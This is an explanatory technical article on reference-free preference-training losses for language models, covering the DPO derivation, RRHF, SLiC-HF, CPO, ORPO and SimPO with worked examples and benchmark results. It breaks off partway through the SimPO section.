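# Preference training without a reference model or loss hyperparameters: SimPO, SimPER and related losses

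## How preference training works and what the reference model does

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a judgement from a person or another model that one response is better. This stage normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to give higher probability to example responses they supply. Comparisons are attractive because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

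That paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss that most later work builds on. DPO trains one copy of the model, the policy, and compares it with a second copy, the reference model, which is frozen as it was before preference training. The loss also contains a constant, beta, that the developer has to choose. Other losses don't use a reference model. SimPO, for example, scores a response by the policy's own average log-probability, and SimPER also has no constants to set. The benefits and drawbacks of removing the reference model depend on what it does in DPO.

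### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Since a product of hundreds of numbers below one is minute, practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

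$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. Dividing the total by $|y|$, which is called length normalisation, gives the average log-probability.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Inverse perplexity is the exponential of the average log-probability, which equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains on this quantity.

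Suppose a preference pair in which the chosen response, the one judged better, has 100 tokens, while the rejected response has 50. Before preference training the model assigns them these values:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 50 |
| Average log-probability | -1.0 | -1.2 |
| Summed log-probability | -100 | -60 |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 3.32 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.37 | 0.30 |

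The two scores rank the responses in opposite order. The sum favors the rejected response by 40 in log-probability, which means the model is about $10^{17}$ times likelier to produce that text word for word. The average favors the chosen response, because the model predicts its typical token better. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes the danger of training on the plain sum. When the chosen response is longer, the policy has to inflate the probabilities of long text to offset the lower sum that comes with length, and the quality of its writing may degenerate.

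### From preferences to rewards

To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that connects them with scores. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on their two scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, as follows:

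$$p(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it, a property DPO relies on.

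Given a dataset of pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the best-fitting scores minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The labels show which response was preferred but not how strongly, so a pair in which the chosen response is slightly better enters the loss in the same form as one in which the rejected response is hopeless. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about ordinary DPO.

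### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The older route from preferences to a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with an SFT model, sample pairs of responses from it and ask people to mark the better one. On these labels they fit a reward model, a separate network that outputs a score for any prompt and response. They then train the policy to write responses that score well, subject to a penalty:

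$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this objective, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model that the policy starts from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

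Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model's scores are reliable only near the text it was trained on, so an unconstrained policy could find text that scores highly without being good. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The procedure is cumbersome because it involves training several language models and sampling from the policy during training. Choosing discrete tokens is also not differentiable, so developers have to use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO).

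### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and solves it on paper. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm shows that this average equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, minus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore that distribution:

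$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can compute for a real model.

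Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only their difference, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains no reward model. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and applying the usual loss for pairs yields DPO:

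$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, with

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, a score computed from the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form loses no generality. For any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This difference affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

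DPO training is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. The loss has no separate KL penalty; according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. This constraint is weaker than the explicit penalty in RLHF, because the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, while the RLHF penalty applies to whatever the policy currently generates.

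### What beta controls

Beta is a loss hyperparameter, a constant inside the loss that the developer must set before training, unlike training hyperparameters such as the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, which every loss needs. In the penalised objective, a larger beta penalises departures from the reference model more heavily. According to the formula for the best policy, if one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, its probability gains an extra factor of about 2.7 when beta is 0.1, but only about 1.1 when beta is 1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

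Beta also shapes the individual training steps. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is a weight that is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin. Pairs that the policy has learned thus stop driving the training. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

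"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested the trade-off between reward and drift by training models to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a classifier's score as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, with several values of beta for DPO and several KL targets for PPO, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO with access to the true reward. On summaries of forum posts, judged by GPT-4, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's did so 57 per cent of the time. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters, and sentiment is a narrow task, but the results help explain why DPO replaced PPO in much of the later research on fixed preference datasets.

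### The reference model as a margin for each pair

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the terms of the DPO loss can change places. Meng and colleagues group the policy's terms together and the reference model's terms together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]-\gamma_{\text{ref}}\Big)$$

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

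Reordering the terms doesn't change the loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) uses the same order, as does the sample code in the DPO paper, which subtracts the reference model's gap from the policy's gap and multiplies the result by beta. This order makes the reference model's role clearer. Because the reference model is frozen, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed number for each pair, and it acts as a margin that the policy's own gap has to exceed. A developer could store it in the dataset beside the two responses.

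In the example pair, with beta at 0.1, the reference model's margin is 0.1 × (-100 + 60) = -4. The policy starts as an identical copy of the reference model, which *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes as the typical arrangement, so its margin is also -4 and the difference is zero. Every pair in the dataset therefore starts with a predicted preference of exactly one half. If training then raises the chosen response from -100 to -95 and lowers the rejected one from -60 to -65, the policy's unscaled gap becomes -30. That is 10 higher than the reference model's gap of -40, so the predicted preference rises to $\sigma(0.1 \times 10)=\sigma(1)=0.73$. The policy still gives the rejected response a much higher summed log-probability than the chosen one, but the DPO loss has fallen because it depends only on improvement over the starting point.

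Deleting the reference model from this loss without replacing it would set the margin to zero. The same pair would then start with a predicted preference of $\sigma(-4)=0.02$, which the loss would treat as a large error even though most of the gap comes from the difference in length. To reach 0.73, the summed log-probabilities would have to shift by 50 in favour of the chosen response, instead of 10. If the lengths were reversed, the pair would start with a high predicted preference and contribute almost nothing to training. According to *ξ-DPO*, removing the reference leaves the chosen and rejected responses out of balance. A loss without a reference model therefore needs another way to put responses on a common scale, and length normalisation is the obvious candidate.

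The reference model does not fully correct for length. It cancels the initial gap, but changes during training still add up token by token. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 raises the total for a 100-token response by 5 and for a 50-token response by 2.5. Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The win rate rose from 15.1 to 21.0 per cent for the model whose preference data had a strong length bias, but fell from 26.8 to 21.7 per cent for the model whose chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths.

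In the same experiment they added a constant margin to DPO, which left the first model unchanged at 15.2 per cent and lowered the second to 23.0. They argue that DPO already has a margin for every pair, from the reference model, so a constant one is unnecessary. That fits the algebra, but two models are little evidence, and a badly sized constant could produce the same result.

Measuring the margin against the reference model also has drawbacks. The policy can reach a low DPO loss more easily where the reference model most strongly favored the worse answer, and less easily where it already favored the better one, so a low loss does not imply that the policy gives the better answer a higher probability. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. The loss does not change when both responses'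 log-probabilities fall by the same amount, so the example pair has the same loss at -105 and -75 as at -95 and -65. The reference model takes up memory and computation during training, which was the first reason to look for a way to avoid using it.

### How researchers score the results

Four benchmarks recur in comparisons of these losses. In three of them the judge is itself a language model.

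AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, each answer them, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges which answer is better. A model can raise its raw win rate by writing longer answers. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the result if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

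Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, many of them technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues selected them from 200,000 queries to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). A judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. The standard win rate does not correct for answer length.

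MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding. In the comparisons of preference losses, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo grades each answer from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, but that judge models can favour padded answers and the answer shown first. With so few questions, small differences in MT-Bench scores mean little. In a test on 20 leading models, Li and colleagues could confidently tell apart only 22.6 per cent of the model pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 87.4 per cent on Arena-Hard.

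GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing, that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of arithmetic. An answer is marked correct if its final number is right, so scoring doesn't require judging style. Researchers who train models on general chat preferences use GSM8K to check whether a model that has become more pleasing in conversation has become worse at arithmetic.

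## Early losses without a reference model: RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO

After training, the policy generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference model. DPO's implicit reward measures how much those probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, so it can rank a pair correctly even when the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. Meng and colleagues made this mismatch a central argument for training without a reference model.

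Take a chosen and a rejected response of 100 tokens each, with these average log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | -1.4 | -1.2 |
| Policy after some training | -1.3 | -1.2 |

Suppose training raises the chosen response's summed log-probability from -140 to -130 and leaves the rejected response's at -120. With beta at 0.1, DPO's implicit reward is now 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. The predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred has risen from 0.5 to 0.73, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Yet the policy is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one.

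Such cases made up almost half of the pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly when Meng and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback, a public set of general chat preferences. It is less clear how much this matters. Part of the mismatch follows from the RLHF objective. Under the formula for the best policy, the true rewards in the example must differ by more than 20 × 0.1 = 2 to overcome the reference model's gap of 20, so even a perfect solution can leave the rejected response more probable. The two responses are also fixed texts, often from other models, so their relative probability is only indirect evidence about the answers the policy generates. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the mismatch is linked to weaker performance.

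Four earlier losses avoid the mismatch because they score responses with the policy's probabilities alone, though they were designed for other reasons. RRHF and SLiC-HF, both from spring 2023, were meant to replace PPO, while CPO and ORPO, from early 2024, were meant to train on preferences with fewer computing resources than DPO. In the table, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the policy's summed log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the per-token averages, and $o_w$ and $o_l$ are odds computed from the inverse perplexities.

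| Loss | Preference term for one pair | SFT term | Loss hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | $\max(0,\;a_l-a_w)$ | $-s_w$ | none |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\;\delta-s_w+s_l)$ | $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$ | $\delta$, $\lambda$ |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l)$ | $-s_w$ | $\beta$, and an SFT weight fixed at 1 |
| ORPO | $-\lambda\log\sigma(\log o_w-\log o_l)$ | $-a_w$ | $\lambda$ |

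All four losses include an SFT term, which raises the probability of a good response. This term is the closest thing they have to a substitute for the reference model.

### RRHF

PPO, as developers usually implement it, keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the reward to expect. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, wanted similar results from one or two. Their method, short for "rank responses to align human feedback", first collects several responses to each prompt, which may come from the model itself, from a stronger model or from people. A reward model or human raters then put them in order. During training the policy scores each response by its average log-probability $a_i$, and the loss penalises every pair that the policy has in the wrong order:

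$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;a_i-a_j)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $y_{\text{best}}$ is the response with the highest reward. For the example pair, the ranking term is -1.2 + 1.3 = 0.1. It reaches zero as soon as the model scores the chosen response as high as the rejected one, because the loss has no margin. The summarisation method that inspired the loss had a margin, but Yuan and colleagues left it out because it took time to tune and the results were good without it. They also added the two terms without weights, after weights of 10 and 100 on the ranking term gave worse results in early trials. The original RRHF, which came about two years before SimPER, therefore has no loss hyperparameters. The version that Meng and colleagues list has an adjustable weight on the SFT term.

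The SFT term has much more influence than the ranking term, even though the two have equal weights. The ranking term averages over tokens while the SFT term sums over them, so for a chosen response of 100 tokens, the SFT term pushes each token's log-probability up 100 times as hard as the ranking term does. As published, the loss is mostly supervised fine-tuning on the best available response, with a small correction for ranking. This is consistent with the results, in which the trained models' rewards came close to the highest reward among the sampled responses, although the authors report that the ranking term was still necessary.

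Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF does not need a KL penalty because it samples its responses before training, whereas PPO trains on text from a policy that keeps changing. But fixed training data do not limit how far the policy moves on other prompts, and only the SFT term in the loss restrains the policy.

The main experiment trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned on instructions, on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. RRHF raised the average reward from -1.18 to -1.03, the same as PPO. The same reward model had ranked the training responses, so human judgement is the better test. Annotators preferred RRHF's answer to PPO's in 27 per cent of comparisons, preferred PPO's in 25 per cent and called the rest ties. RRHF worked less well on plain LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning. It raised the reward, but it also raised the perplexity of the model's output, measured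 with a small GPT-2 model, from 21 to 67. After PPO, the perplexity was 43.

### SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, worked on summarisation and compared responses by their summed log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss, which falls linearly until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by the margin $\delta$, and is zero after that. SLiC-HF sets $\delta$ to 1, so the term is zero once the policy gives the chosen summary about 2.7 times the probability of the rejected one. The second term is the SFT term, with weight $\lambda$. Its target can be a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples, and the choice made little difference. Zhao and colleagues describe this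 term as keeping the policy close to the SFT model, as a KL penalty would, but without a second copy of the weights. In earlier work on the same method, a KL penalty performed about as well.

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and a 770-million-parameter model. A separate 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on human comparisons, judged the results against human-written summaries:

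| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.0% | 24 |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28 |
| SLiC-HF on the human-labelled pairs | 82.9% | 41 |
| SLiC-HF on the model's own samples, ranked by the judge | 86.2% | 38 |

The judge also supplied the training labels for the variant in the last row, which favours that variant. Human raters still broadly agreed with the judge. They compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose the one from SLiC-HF 73 per cent of the time and the human-written one 13 per cent of the time. SLiC-HF also beat a 6-billion-parameter PPO model from earlier research by 66 to 34, but its summaries were a little longer, and the two systems did about equally well at equal length.

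In one variant, Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human-labelled pairs. The model's summaries kept getting longer, and the researchers had to use the ranking model to choose when to stop training. They suspect this happened because other models had written the summaries in those pairs. The summed score cannot be the whole explanation, because training on the model's own samples used the same score without the summaries growing indefinitely.

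### CPO

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed for machine translation, starts from the DPO loss. Suppose the reference model is uniform, meaning that it gives every response the same probability $u$. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ again standing for the policy's summed log-probabilities, the difference between the two implicit rewards becomes

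$$\beta\,(s_w-\log u)-\beta\,(s_l-\log u)=\beta\,(s_w-s_l)$$

The two $u$ terms cancel, so training doesn't require storing or running a reference model. The result is DPO with every pair's margin set to zero.

"Uniform" here means uniform over whole responses. A model that chose uniformly among $V$ possible tokens at each step would give a response the probability $V^{-|y|}$, which shrinks with length. The reference terms would then add up to $\beta(|y_w|-|y_l|)\log V$, a large correction in favour of longer responses. CPO lacks this correction, which matters little in translation, where two versions of a sentence have similar lengths, but much more in open-ended chat.

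Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with a theorem. They replace the reference model with an ideal policy $\pi_w$ that matches the distribution of preferred translations and gives each chosen translation a probability of 1. The only unknown left in the DPO loss is then $\pi_w(y_l\mid x)$, the ideal policy's probability for the rejected translation. Since this can't exceed 1, replacing it with 1 can only make the loss larger, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The result is the loss with a uniform reference, so training on it minimises an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to that constant. Later papers repeat this account, including *InPars+* (2025), which applies CPO to generating training data for search systems.

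The theorem bounds the DPO loss computed with an ideal reference model, while DPO in practice uses the SFT checkpoint. Moreover, the ideal model gives one translation a probability of 1 and every other translation a probability of 0, which makes the constant in the bound infinite. The argument then establishes only the elementary inequality $-\log\sigma(z)\geq -z$, where $z$ is the scaled gap between the two log-probabilities, so the case for CPO depends on its experimental results.

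The SFT term comes from a constraint that the policy stay close to the distribution of preferred translations. Turned into a penalty with weight 1, and with all the probability on the chosen translation, the constraint reduces to $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, or $-s_w$. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w-s_l)\big)-s_w$$

For beta the authors kept DPO's default of 0.1.

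Their practical motive was the quality of human translations. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate these, but the machine's version is often better. On translations into English, an automatic metric called KIWI-XXL rated the output of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, above the human version 73 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore collected three translations of each sentence, from ALMA, GPT-4 and a person. Two metrics scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. With about 22,000 training examples in ten language directions, they trained 12 million added parameters and left the rest of ALMA unchanged. The table gives average KIWI-XXL scores on test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition:

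| System | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA before preference training | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| + SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| + CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 82.60 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 81.19 |

KIWI-XXL also helped to select the training pairs, so the gain could partly reflect its biases. However, selecting pairs with only one of the two metrics still improved the score on the other, and BLEURT, a metric from a different family, rose as well. BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the human translation, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translations from English, but the CPO paper argues that BLEU is a poor guide to strong systems. Human raters also found an improvement, though a more modest one than the metrics suggest. Four bilingual raters compared 400 Chinese-to-English translations and preferred the CPO version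 in 37.5 per cent of cases and the original in 22.2 per cent, with the rest tied.

Much of CPO's lead over DPO appears to come from its SFT term, and dropping the reference model appears mainly to save memory and time. When Xu and colleagues added the SFT term to ordinary DPO, its translations improved markedly, and they acknowledge that this combination could match CPO while using more memory and time. Removing the SFT term from CPO made it worse.

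Replacing the rejected translations with copies of the chosen translations with words missing or out of order also lowered the score for translation out of English, to 83.13. The model learned more from good translations with small faults than from obviously broken ones.

### ORPO

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) went further by merging supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training into a single stage. They first fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked the probability of the rejected ones, which the model never trained on. The chosen and rejected responses became more probable at a similar pace. SFT teaches a model the general style of the data, and rejected responses share much of that style. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) therefore adds a mild penalty for the rejected response during SFT.

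The penalty uses inverse perplexity, written $p$ here, and converts it to odds:

$$o(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{o(y_w)}{o(y_l)}\Big)$$

For the pair with averages of -1.3 and -1.2, the inverse perplexities are 0.273 and 0.301, and the odds are 0.375 and 0.431. The log odds ratio is -0.14, slightly larger in magnitude than the -0.1 difference between the averages. This gives $-\log\sigma(-0.14)=0.77$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, this term adds 0.077 to the loss, while the SFT term adds 1.3.

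The gradient of the odds ratio term, before multiplying by $\lambda$, has a weight and a contrast:

$$-\frac{1}{1+o(y_w)/o(y_l)}\left[\frac{\nabla\log p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\frac{\nabla\log p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right]$$

The weight in front shrinks as the chosen response's odds rise relative to the rejected response's, so pairs that the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little to the gradient, as in DPO. Dividing by $1-p$ increases the gradient for responses that are already likely, by a factor of 1.4 at an inverse perplexity of 0.27 and 10 at 0.9. The paper describes this effect as strongest at low likelihood, but under the formula it is strongest at high likelihood.

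Hong and colleagues use the odds ratio instead of a plain ratio of probabilities. They argue that the log odds ratio covers a wider range for the same two probabilities, so a smaller change in the policy is enough to lower the loss. In their test, the plain ratio quickly drove the rejected responses' log-probability below -4, while the odds ratio did so only after the model had begun to overfit. They worry that suppressing rejected responses so strongly while the model is still learning the domain could make its output degenerate.

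ORPO's remaining loss hyperparameter is $\lambda$, which had a different value for each of the paper's larger models: 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). On Mistral, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the likelihood of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected ones did not fall. At 0.5 the two likelihoods moved apart, and at 1 both fell while the gap between them widened. The model trained with $\lambda$ at 1 did better on MT-Bench's humanities and role-play questions but worse on mathematics, reasoning and information extraction.

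The main results came from training these three models on UltraFeedback alone. The table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, without length control:

| Model | Training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7B | SFT, then DPO | 0.78% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | ORPO | 6.35% |
| Llama-2 Chat, 7B | Meta's own RLHF | 4.96% |
| Llama-2 Chat, 13B | Meta's own RLHF | 7.70% |
| Llama-2, 7B | ORPO | 9.44% |
| Zephyr β (Mistral 7B) | SFT, then DPO | 10.99% |
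| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 11.33% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO, cleaned data | 12.20% |

These were strong scores at the time for a single training stage on a public dataset, but they are less convincing as a comparison of losses. ORPO's lead over Zephyr on the uncleaned data is well within the standard error of about one point. For Llama-2, the paper's own run of SFT followed by DPO produced output that couldn't be evaluated, which suggests a problem with that run more than a weakness of DPO. In controlled tests on smaller models, with a reward model as judge, ORPO beat DPO in 42 per cent of dialogue comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49 per cent at 350 million and 71 per cent at 1.3 billion. ORPO's win rate rose with model size, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate from.

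When Hong and colleagues sampled several answers to the same prompt, ORPO's answers were also less varied than DPO's. Preserving variety was one of the original reasons for the KL penalty. Merging the stages does not always help either, since Meng and colleagues got better results from ORPO when they started it from a model that had already been through SFT.

### Summed or average log-probability

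The four losses differ most when the responses have different lengths. The next table shows the preference term for the equal-length pair above and for the pair from the previous section, in which the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of -1.0 and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of -1.2. The table uses $\delta=1$ for SLiC-HF and $\beta=0.1$ for CPO, and it shows ORPO's term before multiplication by $\lambda$.

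| Loss | Score | Equal lengths, wrong order | Chosen response twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | average | 0.10 | 0 |
| ORPO | average | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| SLiC-HF | sum | 11 | 41 |
| CPO | sum | 1.31 | 4.02 |

The policy already ranks the second pair correctly by average log-probability, but that pair is the worse error by summed log-probability, only because its chosen response is longer. When Meng and colleagues trained CPO on general chat data, its answers were on average 50 per cent longer than SimPO's. RRHF and ORPO avoid this length bias, but both add only a small comparison term to supervised fine-tuning. In the equal-length example, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, ORPO's preference term pushes up the chosen response's probability only about 7 per cent as hard as its SFT term does.

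## SimPO: average log-probability as the reward

RRHF had already ranked responses by average log-probability, but most of its training signal came from its SFT term. SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, has no SFT term, so the comparison between the two responses is the whole loss. Meng and colleagues multiply each response's average by a constant, beta, and subtract a second constant, the target margin gamma, from the difference:

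$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. Dividing by length makes long and short responses comparable. Beta scales the difference between the averages into a difference in reward, and gamma is the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

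Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability because they consider it close to the quantity that guides generation. Developers use this average to rank candidates in beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial answers, and to pick among multiple-choice options. The average matches generation less closely when a model samples its answers, as theirs did on AlpacaEval 2, because the chance of sampling a response depends on the sum of its log-probabilities. In the earlier example, the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average of -1.0, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with an average of -1.2. SimPO's reward ranks the chosen response higher, although its sum is lower (-100 versus -60).

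### The loss for one pair

The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\gamma-\beta(a_w-a_l)\big)\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

The factor in front of the bracket is the weight with which training pushes the chosen response's average up and the rejected response's average down. The table follows the same pair, with beta at 2 and gamma at 1, as the rejected response becomes less likely and the chosen one stays where it was:

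| | At the start | Margin just met | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen average | -1.0 | -1.0 | -1.0 |
| Rejected average | -1.2 | -1.5 | -4.0 |
| Chosen reward | -2.0 | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| Rejected reward | -2.4 | -3.0 | -8.0 |
| Lead minus gamma | -0.6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Loss | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Gradient weight | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.013 |

At the start, the policy already ranks the pair correctly, but its lead of 0.4 is below the margin, so the pair still gets a large gradient weight. When the lead reaches the margin, the weight is still 1.00, whereas SLiC-HF's hinge loss would give no gradient from there on. The weight then falls smoothly, and at a rejected average of -4.0 it is about a hundredth of its starting value.

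An average log-probability can't rise above zero, so the chosen response in this example can add at most 1.0 to the gap between the averages. The gap of 3.0 in the last column has to come mainly from the rejected response. As in DPO, the loss depends only on the gap, so averages of -3.0 and -6.0 would give the same loss as -1.0 and -4.0.

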